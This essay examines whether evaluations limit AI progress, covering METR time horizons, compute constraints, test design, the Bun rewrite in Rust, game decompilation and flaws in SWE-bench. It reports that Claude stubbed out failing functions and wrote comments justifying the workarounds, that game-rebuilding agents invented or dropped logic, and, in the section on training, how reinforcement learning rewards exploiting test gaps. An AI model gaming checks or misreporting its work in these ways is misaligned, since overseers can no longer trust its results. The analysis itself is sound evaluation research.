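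So far, saturation seems to have made progress harder to measure without slowing it much. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR ran into this problem when it tested Claude Opus 4.6. To estimate a model's ability, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR couldn't put a firm upper limit on its ability, and the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might have been a statistical artifact. Anthropic had the same trouble measuring the pace of its own research. In August it said publicly that AI was not yet doubling that pace, but Benzinga reported that saturation had made the company less confident of this. The private version of the report gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup, and METR calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, according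 to Brinsa.

### Compute for experiments

Researchers test an idea by training models with it, which takes chips. If AI lets them produce ideas much faster, they may just end up with a longer queue of experiments.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a way to estimate the effect. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the Anthropic assessment, models capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add up. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one, doubling the total from two to four requires algorithms to contribute three, so algorithmic progress must triple. Cotra estimates that it must rise 2.5- to 3-fold, or 2- to 3-fold after allowing for doubt about the size and cause of the acceleration.

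Algorithmic progress in turn depends on researchers' labor and on compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

progress in algorithms ∝ √(labor × experiment compute).

If experiment compute stays the same, tripling the left side takes nine times the labor, and doubling it takes four times. Cotra adjusts upward to about tenfold, a very uncertain estimate, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

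If these numbers are anywhere near right, a tenfold increase in research labor has only doubled the pace of progress. Much of the potential speedup is lost because compute for experiments didn't grow along with labor.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives compute an even larger role. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but Anthropic may have expanded the compute it uses to test ideas. It had good reason to, because researchers who produce more ideas can use more experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI multiplies labor and Anthropic multiplies research compute by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the resulting speedup and compute for 45%. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, and 55% of that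 is 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, but Anthropic might not have been able to get the chips, or might have needed them to serve customers. Tadepalli's account also partly conflicts with Cotra's, because Cotra's tenfold figure assumes that compute for experiments grew no faster than before. If it grew faster, researchers needed less help from AI to double the pace.

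Neither formula has a separate term for evaluation, so deciding what an experiment should measure and whether the result is good counts as labor. If AI sped up everything researchers do except this, they would feel much faster in their own work, but the company would speed up far less. Cotra attributes this same pattern largely to limited compute. The formulas can't establish that compute is the scarce input, only what follows if it is.

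The figure of 12 is also weak evidence. METR itself considered the polls, in which staff voted with emoji, very loose. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already objected to a staff survey about AI use. Its reasons included the survey's small sample, the survey's framing, and earlier METR research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

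Compute may also set the pace through its role in training. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's early 2026 figures, estimates that the length of task models can finish was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of compute spending. Until then, developers can increase spending on reinforcement learning quickly because they started from a small base. On this account, a developer with all the graders it wanted would still slow down once it could no longer multiply its compute so fast.

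Longer tasks should make compute a tighter constraint. In reinforcement learning, a model has to finish an attempt before it gets a score, so a six-hour attempt uses six hours of computing to produce a single grade. Even a perfect grader wouldn't remove the need for that computing. In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, Goedecke takes up the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's question of why this hadn't slowed progress more. Since progress hasn't slowed much, the compute needed for longer attempts can't yet be a tight limit.

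Data is harder to assign to one side of the debate. Pre-training text doesn't need a grader, so a shortage of it would have nothing to do with evaluations. But companies such as Mercor sell questions and grading criteria, and a developer that can't get enough of these is short of both data and evaluations.

### Skills that spread to hard-to-check tasks

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, estimates that models are only a couple of years behind on hard-to-check tasks and are catching up. Wei's verifier's law predicts that AI will improve fastest where answers are easy to check, and many people conclude that AI will stall on work that requires taste or judgment. Todd thinks they confuse AI being worse at such work with AI improving slowly at it.

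Todd gives two reasons. First, verifiability is "just a matter of degree", so the usual training methods still work when checking is slow, but take longer. Second, models apply some of what they learn on easily checked tasks to other tasks. A model that learns to plan and catch its own errors while fixing code might do the same when writing a legal memo.

Philosophy ought to be one of the hardest cases. The nonprofit Redwood Research built a benchmark called LMCA from more than a thousand conceptual arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Experts and models both score each argument, and Redwood compares the results. Models have improved steadily since 2023, and if that trend continues, they will match human experts in the first half of 2028. Another benchmark tests research taste, the ability to choose good experiments. Models design experiments toward a goal such as adapting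 a model to a specific task, and those with better taste reach the same performance with less compute. Progress on this benchmark sped up around the start of 2026. In law, GPT-5.4 couldn't complete any of the tasks in a test by the legal AI company Harvey in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November.

Todd grants that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills, though probably still fast.

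These examples are strong evidence against the idea that AI improves only at math and code, but weaker evidence that evaluations don't matter, because each is an evaluation that somebody worked out how to build. The research-taste benchmark measures taste by the compute it saves. LMCA measures agreement with expert opinion, so a model that reasoned better than the experts could lose points for it. Todd's examples therefore also fit Wei's point that good preparation can make a task easier to verify.

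Outsiders rarely know what developers train on, so they usually can't tell how the models got better at these tasks. If developers never trained on anything similar, the skills must have carried over from other training, and a model can improve at a task before anyone writes a test for it. If developers paid lawyers to write thousands of graded legal tasks, as the data industry's sales suggest some do, the gains in law depended on evaluation work.

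Some of Todd's evidence doesn't come from tests. Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds, called AI's output mostly "garbage" in January 2026. Four months later he said that agents were doing in hours or days what used to take people with master's degrees and PhDs weeks or months. Spending on AI for law roughly tripled in 2026. About 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated, and they bring in about 10% of revenue. On average, they earn less than half as much per book as other books, so part of their success is that they are cheap to produce.

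Revenue is a broader measure. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Benchmark authors had no influence on these figures, and the revenue pays for more compute. But revenue also rises when companies get better at selling or when customers start using abilities that models already had, so it can show that AI is becoming more useful but not what caused the change.

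### Learning from users

Developers can also give people a product and observe what happens, as Anthropic did in the early development of Claude Code. Use now produces a large amount of evidence. For a study of how people work with Claude Code, Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The tasks came from real use, so nobody had to invent them or make them realistic.

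Customer complaints can replace written tasks. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a system at software engineer Luu's workplace that turns support chats and emails into proposed code changes. A person reviews every fix, and the company hasn't yet found a false positive. Because customers supply the problems and reviewers grade the fixes, no one has to prepare a test set. But the system can only go as fast as the reviewers do.

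Live comparison gathers judgments on a larger scale. On the website Arena, a user types a request, gets replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, as AI Engineer explains in its notes on a 2026 conference talk. Users choose the tasks, so the test changes as their interests do. Todd uses Arena's votes to show that models have improved steadily at creative writing, which has no answer key. The votes record what people prefer on a quick reading, so they are better for judging a poem than a long piece of code whose faults appear a month later.

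Some people who build with AI trust this kind of judgment over benchmark scores. In Interconnects' *Crafting a good (reasoning) model*, Lambert asks why some models excel on every benchmark but flop in normal use, and answers that making a good model sometimes means turning down a method that raises scores and supporting a colleague who wants something harder to measure. ZeroPath's *On Recent AI Model Progress* describes the same gap from a customer's side. The start-up's security scanner had improved a lot over several months, but the gains came from "regular engineering". Newer models with higher SWE-bench scores had made little difference, and founders of other AI start-ups reported much the same. These accounts show that a team can make progress while ignoring public benchmarks, but not that it can do without its own tests.

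Ng, who called evaluations a barrier to progress, also thinks teams make them a bigger barrier than necessary. In *We Iterate on Models. We Can Iterate on Evals, Too*, Ng observes that teams put off writing evals because they think they need to create 100 or 1,000 examples first. Ng suggests starting with about five examples and a crude measure. If a support agent is supposed to issue a refund and write a suitable message, the first eval can check only the refund. The team then improves the product and the eval in parallel, and changes the eval whenever it ranks two versions differently from a skilled human judge. The team relies on human judgment at first and gradually shifts to the automated eval.

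Five examples can reveal a large improvement but not much else. If one version of the agent handles 60% of requests correctly and a new version handles 80%, and each gets five independent attempts, the new version scores higher about 64% of the time, ties 21% of the time and scores lower 14% of the time. A team making its first big improvements can accept those odds, particularly if people also read the outputs, but five examples are too few for a developer looking for a gain of one or two percentage points.

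A bigger problem with learning from use is that it takes a long time. Goedecke, a software engineer, gives GPT-5 as an example in *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*. At launch most people thought it was weak. Three months later Goedecke considered it and its coding version very strong, and preferred the coding version for agent work. Goedecke trusts neither quick impressions nor evals, since developers have every reason to tune their models for evals. The reliable way to judge a model is to give it real work, but a person can judge the result only by working on the same problem, so anyone who tries a new model may waste a lot of time finding out that it is no good.

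Goedecke expects this to get harder as models improve. A weak chess player can tell a terrible chess program from a strong one, but can't tell a 1980s program from a modern one with double its rating, because both beat the player every time. Similarly, users may feel that progress has stopped even though models have improved beyond those users' ability to judge them. If so, feedback from ordinary users will be least useful for the strongest models, and developers will need experts or carefully built tests instead.

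Careful experiments can also fail to show how much a product helps people, even when millions use it every day. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source programmers by 20% in early 2025, and began a larger study that August to see whether this had changed. METR (2026) reported that the new data gave an unreliable signal. More programmers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and losing them probably made the tools look less helpful than they were.

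### Where the two views part

Both sides can accept most of this evidence. Much of their disagreement is about how hard it is to specify a good result. If a customer complaint and a few examples are usually enough to specify one, tests can keep up with faster coding. If saying exactly what counts as correct takes as much thought as doing the work, people will spend more and more of their time defining correctness as AI takes over the rest.

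The two views also differ over how much time and compute evaluations take. An evaluation may take months to write and stop being useful within a year, or it may need so much compute that less is left for the experiments it is meant to assess. In the second case, a developer could be short of compute because evaluation uses so much of it, and both views would be partly right.

A cheap test doesn't help if its scores are wrong. METR's doubling is a doubling in real ability only if AECI tracks ability, and a developer with misleading scores can move quickly in the wrong direction until its users notice. Developers with less valid tests have to depend more on the slow kind of learning that Goedecke describes.

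The view that evaluations set the pace also assumes that writing them will stay slow while other work speeds up. If models can write sound tests and find the faults in them, evaluation will speed up along with coding, and developers will be waiting for chips and users instead. If they can't, each improvement in coding will give people more results to judge.

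## How specifying by tests differs from writing code

As AI writes more of the code, people spend more of their time deciding whether the code does what they want. Tests can check part of this. A program gives instructions for producing a result, while a test defines which results are acceptable, however the program produces them. People can write a test without knowing how to produce the result, so testing can take far less work than programming. But they still need to know what makes a result acceptable, and the test covers only the cases it tries.

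### Checking a sorted list

Suppose a programmer wants to sort a list of numbers from smallest to largest. One program finds the smallest number, moves it to the front and repeats this with the rest. A faster one splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the two. The instructions have little in common, but the same test works for both.

An obvious test for a sorting program is that no number in the output may be larger than the one after it. A program that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The test writer therefore adds a second test, that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, each repeated the same number of times. Without the requirement on repeats, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and pass, since the output has every number in the input and no new ones. With both tests, each list has exactly one acceptable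 output.

The two checks completely specify sorting, but tests apply them only to the lists on which somebody runs the program. There are about 1.8 × 10^19 lists of just two whole numbers between zero and about four billion, and a computer that tested a billion every second would need almost 600 years to try them all. A program that sorts correctly except that it drops the last number from any list longer than 1,000 will pass every test on shorter lists.

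The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. He wanted programmers to prove mathematically that their programs were correct. A proof covers every input, but it shows only that the program meets its specification. A programmer who left the second check out of the specification could prove that the empty-list program sorts correctly.

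Sorting is also unusual because the checks work without anyone knowing the right answer in advance. For most programs, the tester needs some other way to tell whether an output is right. Software engineers call this an oracle, and the difficulty of getting one is the oracle problem. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described programs as "non-testable" if no oracle exists or if using one would be too difficult. People write many of these programs because they don't know the answer.

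Testers who don't know the correct output can still catch some errors by comparing the program with another one that does the same job, or by checking that its outputs are consistent with each other. For example, a tester may not know the shortest route between two towns, but if every road runs both ways, the shortest route back should be just as long. A route planner that adds a mile to every journey would still pass this check.

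### Checking a summary

Suppose the task is to summarize a 40-page report on a factory's year. The author of the test might start with a limit of 200 words. An empty page passes, so the author adds a minimum of 150. A copy of the report's first 150 words then passes, so the author forbids copying long passages.

To catch made-up facts, the author requires every number in the summary to appear in the report. If the report gives a 5.2% rise in output and an 11.8% rise in accidents, a summary that swaps the two figures passes, but a good summary that rounds 11.8% to "about 12%" fails. The check is both too loose and too strict, and fixing one fault tends to make the other worse.

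None of this tests whether the summary includes what matters. The author could list the points it must cover, such as the accidents, a new production line and a drop in profit, but someone would first have to read the report and decide what is important, which is most of the work of summarizing it. The list also can't be reused for the next report, whereas the sorting checks work for any list of numbers. Even for the same report, an investor and a safety inspector would want different points.

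A model acting as judge can apply a general rule, such as "covers the main findings", to a summary of any report. The test's author then needs people to grade some summaries, to check whether the judge's verdicts match those of the summaries' intended readers.

Those people may not know what they want until they see some summaries. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues had nine practitioners write criteria for a model's outputs and grade examples. The participants needed criteria to grade, but grading also helped them work out their criteria. Some added criteria after seeing a new kind of mistake, and some reinterpreted existing ones. Shankar and colleagues named this effect criteria drift, and it is what Husain saw at Honeycomb. In the factory example, the author might read a summary that presents every figure as final, and only then realize that a summary has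 to mention which figures are provisional.

The study was small, but if its finding holds generally, nobody can finish a test like this before the first outputs exist. The test's author may also have to revisit the criteria when a new model makes new kinds of mistakes. Sorting doesn't have this problem, because no output would change anyone's mind about what a sorted list is.

Karpathy also uses the contrast between specifying and verifying to predict which jobs computers will take over. In the 1980s they took over jobs with a fixed procedure, such as typing or bookkeeping, and now he expects them to take over jobs whose results someone can verify. For a model to practice a task, he says, it must be possible to start a new attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and reward each attempt automatically.

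Sorting meets all three. A model can also attempt a summary any number of times at little cost, so summarizing lacks only the automatic reward. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI*, a reply to Karpathy, welcomes the focus on verification but warns that verification might be harder than training the models.

### Work that comes with an answer key

AI has sometimes done years' worth of programming in days or months because there was already something to check the work against. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one of the largest examples. Bun runs software written in JavaScript. Its 535,496 lines of code were in Zig, a language that requires programmers to manage memory themselves, and their mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. The compiler for Rust, another language, catches many of these mistakes before the program runs. Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that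 three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate it into Rust. With a pre-release Claude model, the job took 11 days and cost about $165,000 in computing at list prices.

Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they could run on the Rust version just as they had on the Zig one. On Linux, about 60,000 tests made 1.4 million checks. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Two days after the first run on Bun's automated testing system, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner didn't skip or delete any tests, and made sure they were running before accepting the new code. In July, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found signs of the new version in his installation of Claude Code.

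Besides using tests, Sumner had at least two other copies of Claude review each piece of code and look for reasons it wouldn't work. The old Zig code also showed what each part was supposed to do.

Weaker checks quickly caused trouble. At one stage, Sumner asked Claude to make every part of the program compile, meaning the Rust compiler would accept it. Claude replaced functions that had errors with stubs, which, like the empty list, met the stated condition without doing the job. Claude also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

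Even the full set of tests missed some bugs. The Rust version passed every test but introduced 19 known bugs, all of which Sumner's team has since fixed. In one case, Claude had left a placeholder value in the code that stores file names, which cut the number of names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some real projects needed. In another, a line that updated the development server sat inside a check that Rust removes from finished builds, so the update worked during development but was missing from the released program. The tests had also missed bugs in the old version, since the Rust version fixes 128 bugs present in a Zig release.

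Anthropic owns Bun and sells the model that did the work, so Sumner has an interest in the project looking good. The 11 days also exclude the time spent writing the tests. Sumner started Bun in 2021, so the team had five years to build up the suite by 2026.

Willison had a similar experience with a smaller project. In a Hacker News discussion, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, he writes that the hard part had been finding a task that justified letting an agent work for hours. He found one in a Python program for reading web pages, which he had an agent translate into JavaScript. The task came with 9,200 existing tests, and the agent worked on it for more than four hours.

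Old video games allow an even stricter check. Hobbyists rebuild a game's source code to study it, modify it or run it on new machines. In a "matching" decompilation, they write code that the original compiler turns into a byte-for-byte copy of the file the publisher shipped. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* calls this an answer key. An agent can rewrite a function, compile it, compare the bytes and try again for hours without a person grading its work. TechSpot also credits volunteers, who had spent five or six years on many of the projects that AI is now finishing.

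Several people used to need years to do work on this scale for a medium-sized game, according to the administrator of decomp.dev, a site that tracked such projects. Koebler (2026) reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that the site closed in October 2026 because AI had broken the community side of the hobby.

One project showed what happens when the original program is available but nobody has defined what counts as matching it. Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, describes using agents to rebuild a first-person shooter over three months. In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They rebuilt about 80% of the game. It started, showed its menu and loaded maps, and the code was easy to read.

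But much of the code was wrong. The agents had invented some logic and removed other logic they judged unnecessary. They had also replaced simple settings with lookup tables that were orders of magnitude slower. Heumann blames this on the team never having properly defined "correctness". The team had also asked for bug fixes and modernization, so the reviewer couldn't always tell a mistake from an improvement. When the coding agents left comments explaining why they had departed from the original, the reviewer tended to accept them without checking.

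Heumann's team decided it needed an automated check, which Heumann calls "the Oracle", to pass or fail each function by comparing it with the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that 83% of the functions now match byte for byte. This figure means far more than the 80% from the first month, which counted functions the agents had rewritten, whether or not they were correct.

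In *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, Lewis wants code that not only matches the original bytes but could plausibly have been written by a programmer of the time, with simple logic and sensible data structures. Such code makes later functions easier to rebuild. A person has to check for these qualities, because code that uses a strange trick to make the compiler produce the right bytes also gets a perfect match.

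### When passing and being right come apart

The tests in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 Python bugs, also came from real projects. Developers had usually written them to check one particular fix, but the benchmark used them to judge any fix a model produced.

OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers screen 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three experts reviewing each one. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the tests.

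Its auditors examined 138 problems that the o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow because they required details of a particular solution, such as a function name that a correct fix had no reason to use. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked for things that were not in the problem description. Another 5.1% had other faults.

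The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, so a model that scored 80.9% could gain only about 3 more points. Epoch AI estimated a lower error rate of 5% to 10%, partly because the projects' maintainers had accepted all of the original fixes. That is good evidence that the original fixes work, but it doesn't show that the tests would accept a different fix that works equally well.

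Some models did pass tests that should have been nearly impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 of them. One required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description didn't ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the Django project had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different developers, and each could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. This is called contamination, which means that a model's training data included test questions or answers. Contamination also made the narrow tests misleading, because a model that remembered the original fix could pass them while one that worked out its own correct fix failed.

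OpenAI recommended *SWE-Bench Pro* as a replacement, and later withdrew that advice as well. The best score on the benchmark's public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, a model that passed every sound task would score about 70%. On that estimate, at least ten points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks.

Some of those tasks are broken because their tests are too weak. The engineers who reviewed *SWE-Bench Pro* thought that incomplete fixes could pass in 9.4% of its tasks. OpenAI attributes the problem to how people working on shared code decide what a change should do. They settle it in long discussions, and the description, code and tests each record only part of what they agreed. A programmer who took part can fill in the rest, but a model that sees only the description can't.

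In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR studied whether code that passes the tests is also acceptable to a project's maintainers. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.) Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR told them the patches passed the automated tests and asked whether they would merge each one.

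Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their own earlier decisions, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches. They accepted only 68% of these, though the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore treated a 68% acceptance rate as a perfect score. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

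Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch after getting comments. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models might do better. Maintainers' scores seemed to rise more slowly than test scores, but that result disappears when METR includes only models that were the best available at their release.

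METR's study found little sign of the fault that most concerned OpenAI, which was tests rejecting valid patches. The maintainers reviewed some failed patches for 27 bugs and found a valid patch for only one bug. But OpenAI had picked problems that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests are more likely to be the cause, while METR's small sample included weaker models, which fail many fair tests because their fixes are wrong. METR's review would also miss a bad test if the patch it rejected was wrong anyway.

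The 68% reflects a limit that better tests would not remove. If experienced maintainers reject about a third of the patches that their own projects once accepted, there is no fixed standard for a test to capture. METR also had the maintainers estimate how close each human patch was to being acceptable, and on average they put it about 90% of the way there. They mostly agreed on what was broadly right but disagreed about the finishing touches.

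### Why training finds the gaps

Programmers have relied on incomplete tests for decades, and this has mostly worked. Someone fixing a bug usually wants it gone. They know that deleting the feature or hiding the error message wouldn't help, and they may have to work with the code next month. The test only has to catch their mistakes, because they already share the intention of the person who wrote it.

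Reinforcement learning rewards a model only for passing, and a passing score contains no information about whether the model did what the author wanted.

The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a test has a gap that a model exploits once in 1,000 attempts. A company that runs its 50-task test once has about a 95% chance of never seeing the exploit. A training run with a million attempts would reward it about 1,000 times.

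The harm this does depends on how often the model solves the task properly. On an easy task that it solves properly half the time, exploits make up 0.2% of the passing attempts. If it solves the task properly once in 128 attempts, about the difficulty that makers of training environments aim for, the share is 11%. At once in 10,000 attempts, the share is 91%, and training mostly teaches the model to exploit the gap. A test that works well for easy tasks can therefore do harm when a developer uses it to teach a model something it can barely do.

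This can also happen outside training. Sumner's agents kept working until the compiler stopped reporting errors, and stubs were one way to make it stop. An engineer who generates 100 fixes and keeps one that passes the tests is also selecting for whatever passes, including fixes that exploit a gap in the tests.

Selection can have the same effect on people. Decomp.dev displayed how much of each game volunteers had rebuilt, and its administrator had designed it so that the rising percentage would keep them motivated. When every fraction of a percent took a lot of human effort, most people who raised the number presumably cared about the game. Koebler quotes the administrator as writing that the site became "a hollow numbers game" once anyone with an AI subscription could raise it. The measure hadn't changed, but more people were now trying to raise it for its own sake.

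Models exploit gaps in real tests, and closing the gaps can be difficult because each new check may have gaps of its own. A test author can add a rule against stubs after seeing them, as Sumner did, but has to imagine an exploit to block it before any model has tried it.

### When the test is easier to write than the program

Writing the test is easier when a few properties fully define a good result. Two checks are enough for sorting, and they stay the same however complicated the sorting program becomes. Likewise, a test for breaking a large number into its prime factors only has to multiply the factors together and check that each one is prime.

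Specifying by tests is also easier when a trusted version of the result already exists. The old program then serves as the oracle, and the author doesn't have to explain why its behavior is right. This suits translations, copies and attempts to make a program faster without changing what it does. It doesn't help with features the old program never had. Once Heumann's team also wanted to fix bugs and modernize the game, the original was no longer a complete guide. The team later put modernization aside to concentrate on reproducing the original behavior.

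Writing one test for a bug fix is usually easy, but writing a test that accepts every good fix and rejects every bad one is much harder. The engineer who fixed the bug can quickly write a check that her own solution works. To judge other people's solutions, she has to think of other ways to fix the bug, and of ways to appear to fix it without fixing it. On a small bug, that could easily take longer than the fix. The human patches in METR's sample changed only about 17 lines on average.

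Writing the test is harder than doing the work when what counts as good depends on the reader, or when people discover their criteria only by looking at results. A skilled writer can summarize the factory report in an afternoon without stating what makes a summary good. Someone who wants a test has to state those criteria, then check that applying them also gives the right result for summaries no skilled writer would produce.

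Nobody needs the test for a single summary, because someone can read the summary in a few minutes. The test is worth the effort only if someone will use it many times, such as when a developer trains a model on thousands of reports or a company changes models every few weeks. The test also has to be most reliable in these cases, because each attempt is another chance to find a gap in it.

The Bun and game projects partly support the view that evaluations can limit progress. They show that AI can do a great deal of work very quickly once a good check exists. But their checks came from years of earlier work, by Bun's developers in one case and by the original game makers and volunteers in the other. Most new products have no old version to copy and no existing tests, so the time people spend writing tests has to count as part of the job.

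## How long an evaluation takes to write and how soon it wears out

METR has published how it built its suite of software tasks and how many hours that took, so the suite is a good case for measuring this work. To calculate a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, METR needs to know how long each task takes a person. As models improve, the tasks that still challenge them get longer, and timing people on them takes longer too.

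### Timing people

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are short tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, that take a person 30 seconds or less. Another 97, from a set called HCAST, take between a minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix an error in the input files for a simulation of molecules. The last seven, from a set called RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each.

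METR hired specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and generally gave them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of the specialists' attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR pays at least $50 an hour. At that rate, the attempts would cost about $126,000. METR's staff also spent several researcher-years collecting these times.

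Nearly all of the hours went into 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, of which only 286 succeeded. METR uses completion times only from successful attempts, so it paid for almost nine hours of work per usable time. For 21 tasks, researchers had to estimate the completion time instead.

METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts at a task. If one person takes two hours and another eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five. In AXRP's *47*, a podcast interview, METR's David Rein explains that some people take many times as long as others, and METR doesn't want the slowest to dominate the result.

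Rein also says that failed attempts are informative, since a task that a specialist fails is probably hard, but that METR would need more people per task to use them well. Leaving failures out makes tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included failed attempts and got time horizons 28% to 47% longer.

Task times depend even more on who does the task. When METR tried its method on problems in its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR's times are closer to those of a contractor or a new hire, so a "two-hour task" might take an experienced employee much less than two hours.

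With the times in hand, METR runs a model on every task and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t* and the model's horizon is *h*, the model's chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. The number *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At *β* = 1, the model passes 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and 20% of tasks four times as long. Real models come close to this. Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task a model completes 80% of the time is between a sixth and a quarter of its 50% horizon.

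Errors in the human times affect single horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler calculates that if METR's times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones. This has not been tested.

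### Running out of long tasks

One attempt at a task gives information about a model's horizon in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of passing. This is 0.25 when the model passes half the time and about 0.02 when it passes 98% of the time, so an attempt at a task near the horizon gives about 13 times as much information as an attempt at an easy one. A suite with hundreds of tasks can still contain very few that help measure the best models.

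In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of its suite. It added 73 tasks and removed some others, for a total of 228, and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the margin of error fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

All of these tasks were already in HCAST but had been left out of the first version because they hadn't yet passed its quality checks. Of the 53 tasks that METR revised, 27 got a new definition, 13 a new human time and 13 both. METR more than doubled the number of long tasks, but the number of those with measured human times fell from six to five, and the rest had only estimates.

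That matters because errors in the times tend to inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). One correction would cut those horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

Changing the tasks also changed the trend, cutting the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, even though the two versions shared many tasks. This is a bigger shift than any ErnestScribbler got by changing the human times, so METR's choice of tasks may affect the trend more than the exact time people take on them.

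The new suite was up to date for about three weeks. On February 20, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, estimating its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours, the figure he remembered, to 8 or 20. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) also advises against taking the specific number literally, partly because the times for long tasks are more often guesses. She still treated the result as a sign that progress had outpaced her January forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026.

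METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes version 1.1 as "nearly saturated". When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

METR had already been building longer tasks for some time, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Kinniment and colleagues published results on much longer tasks a year later, in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite also has more open-ended tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that, on the new suite, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Its figures come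 from The Information.

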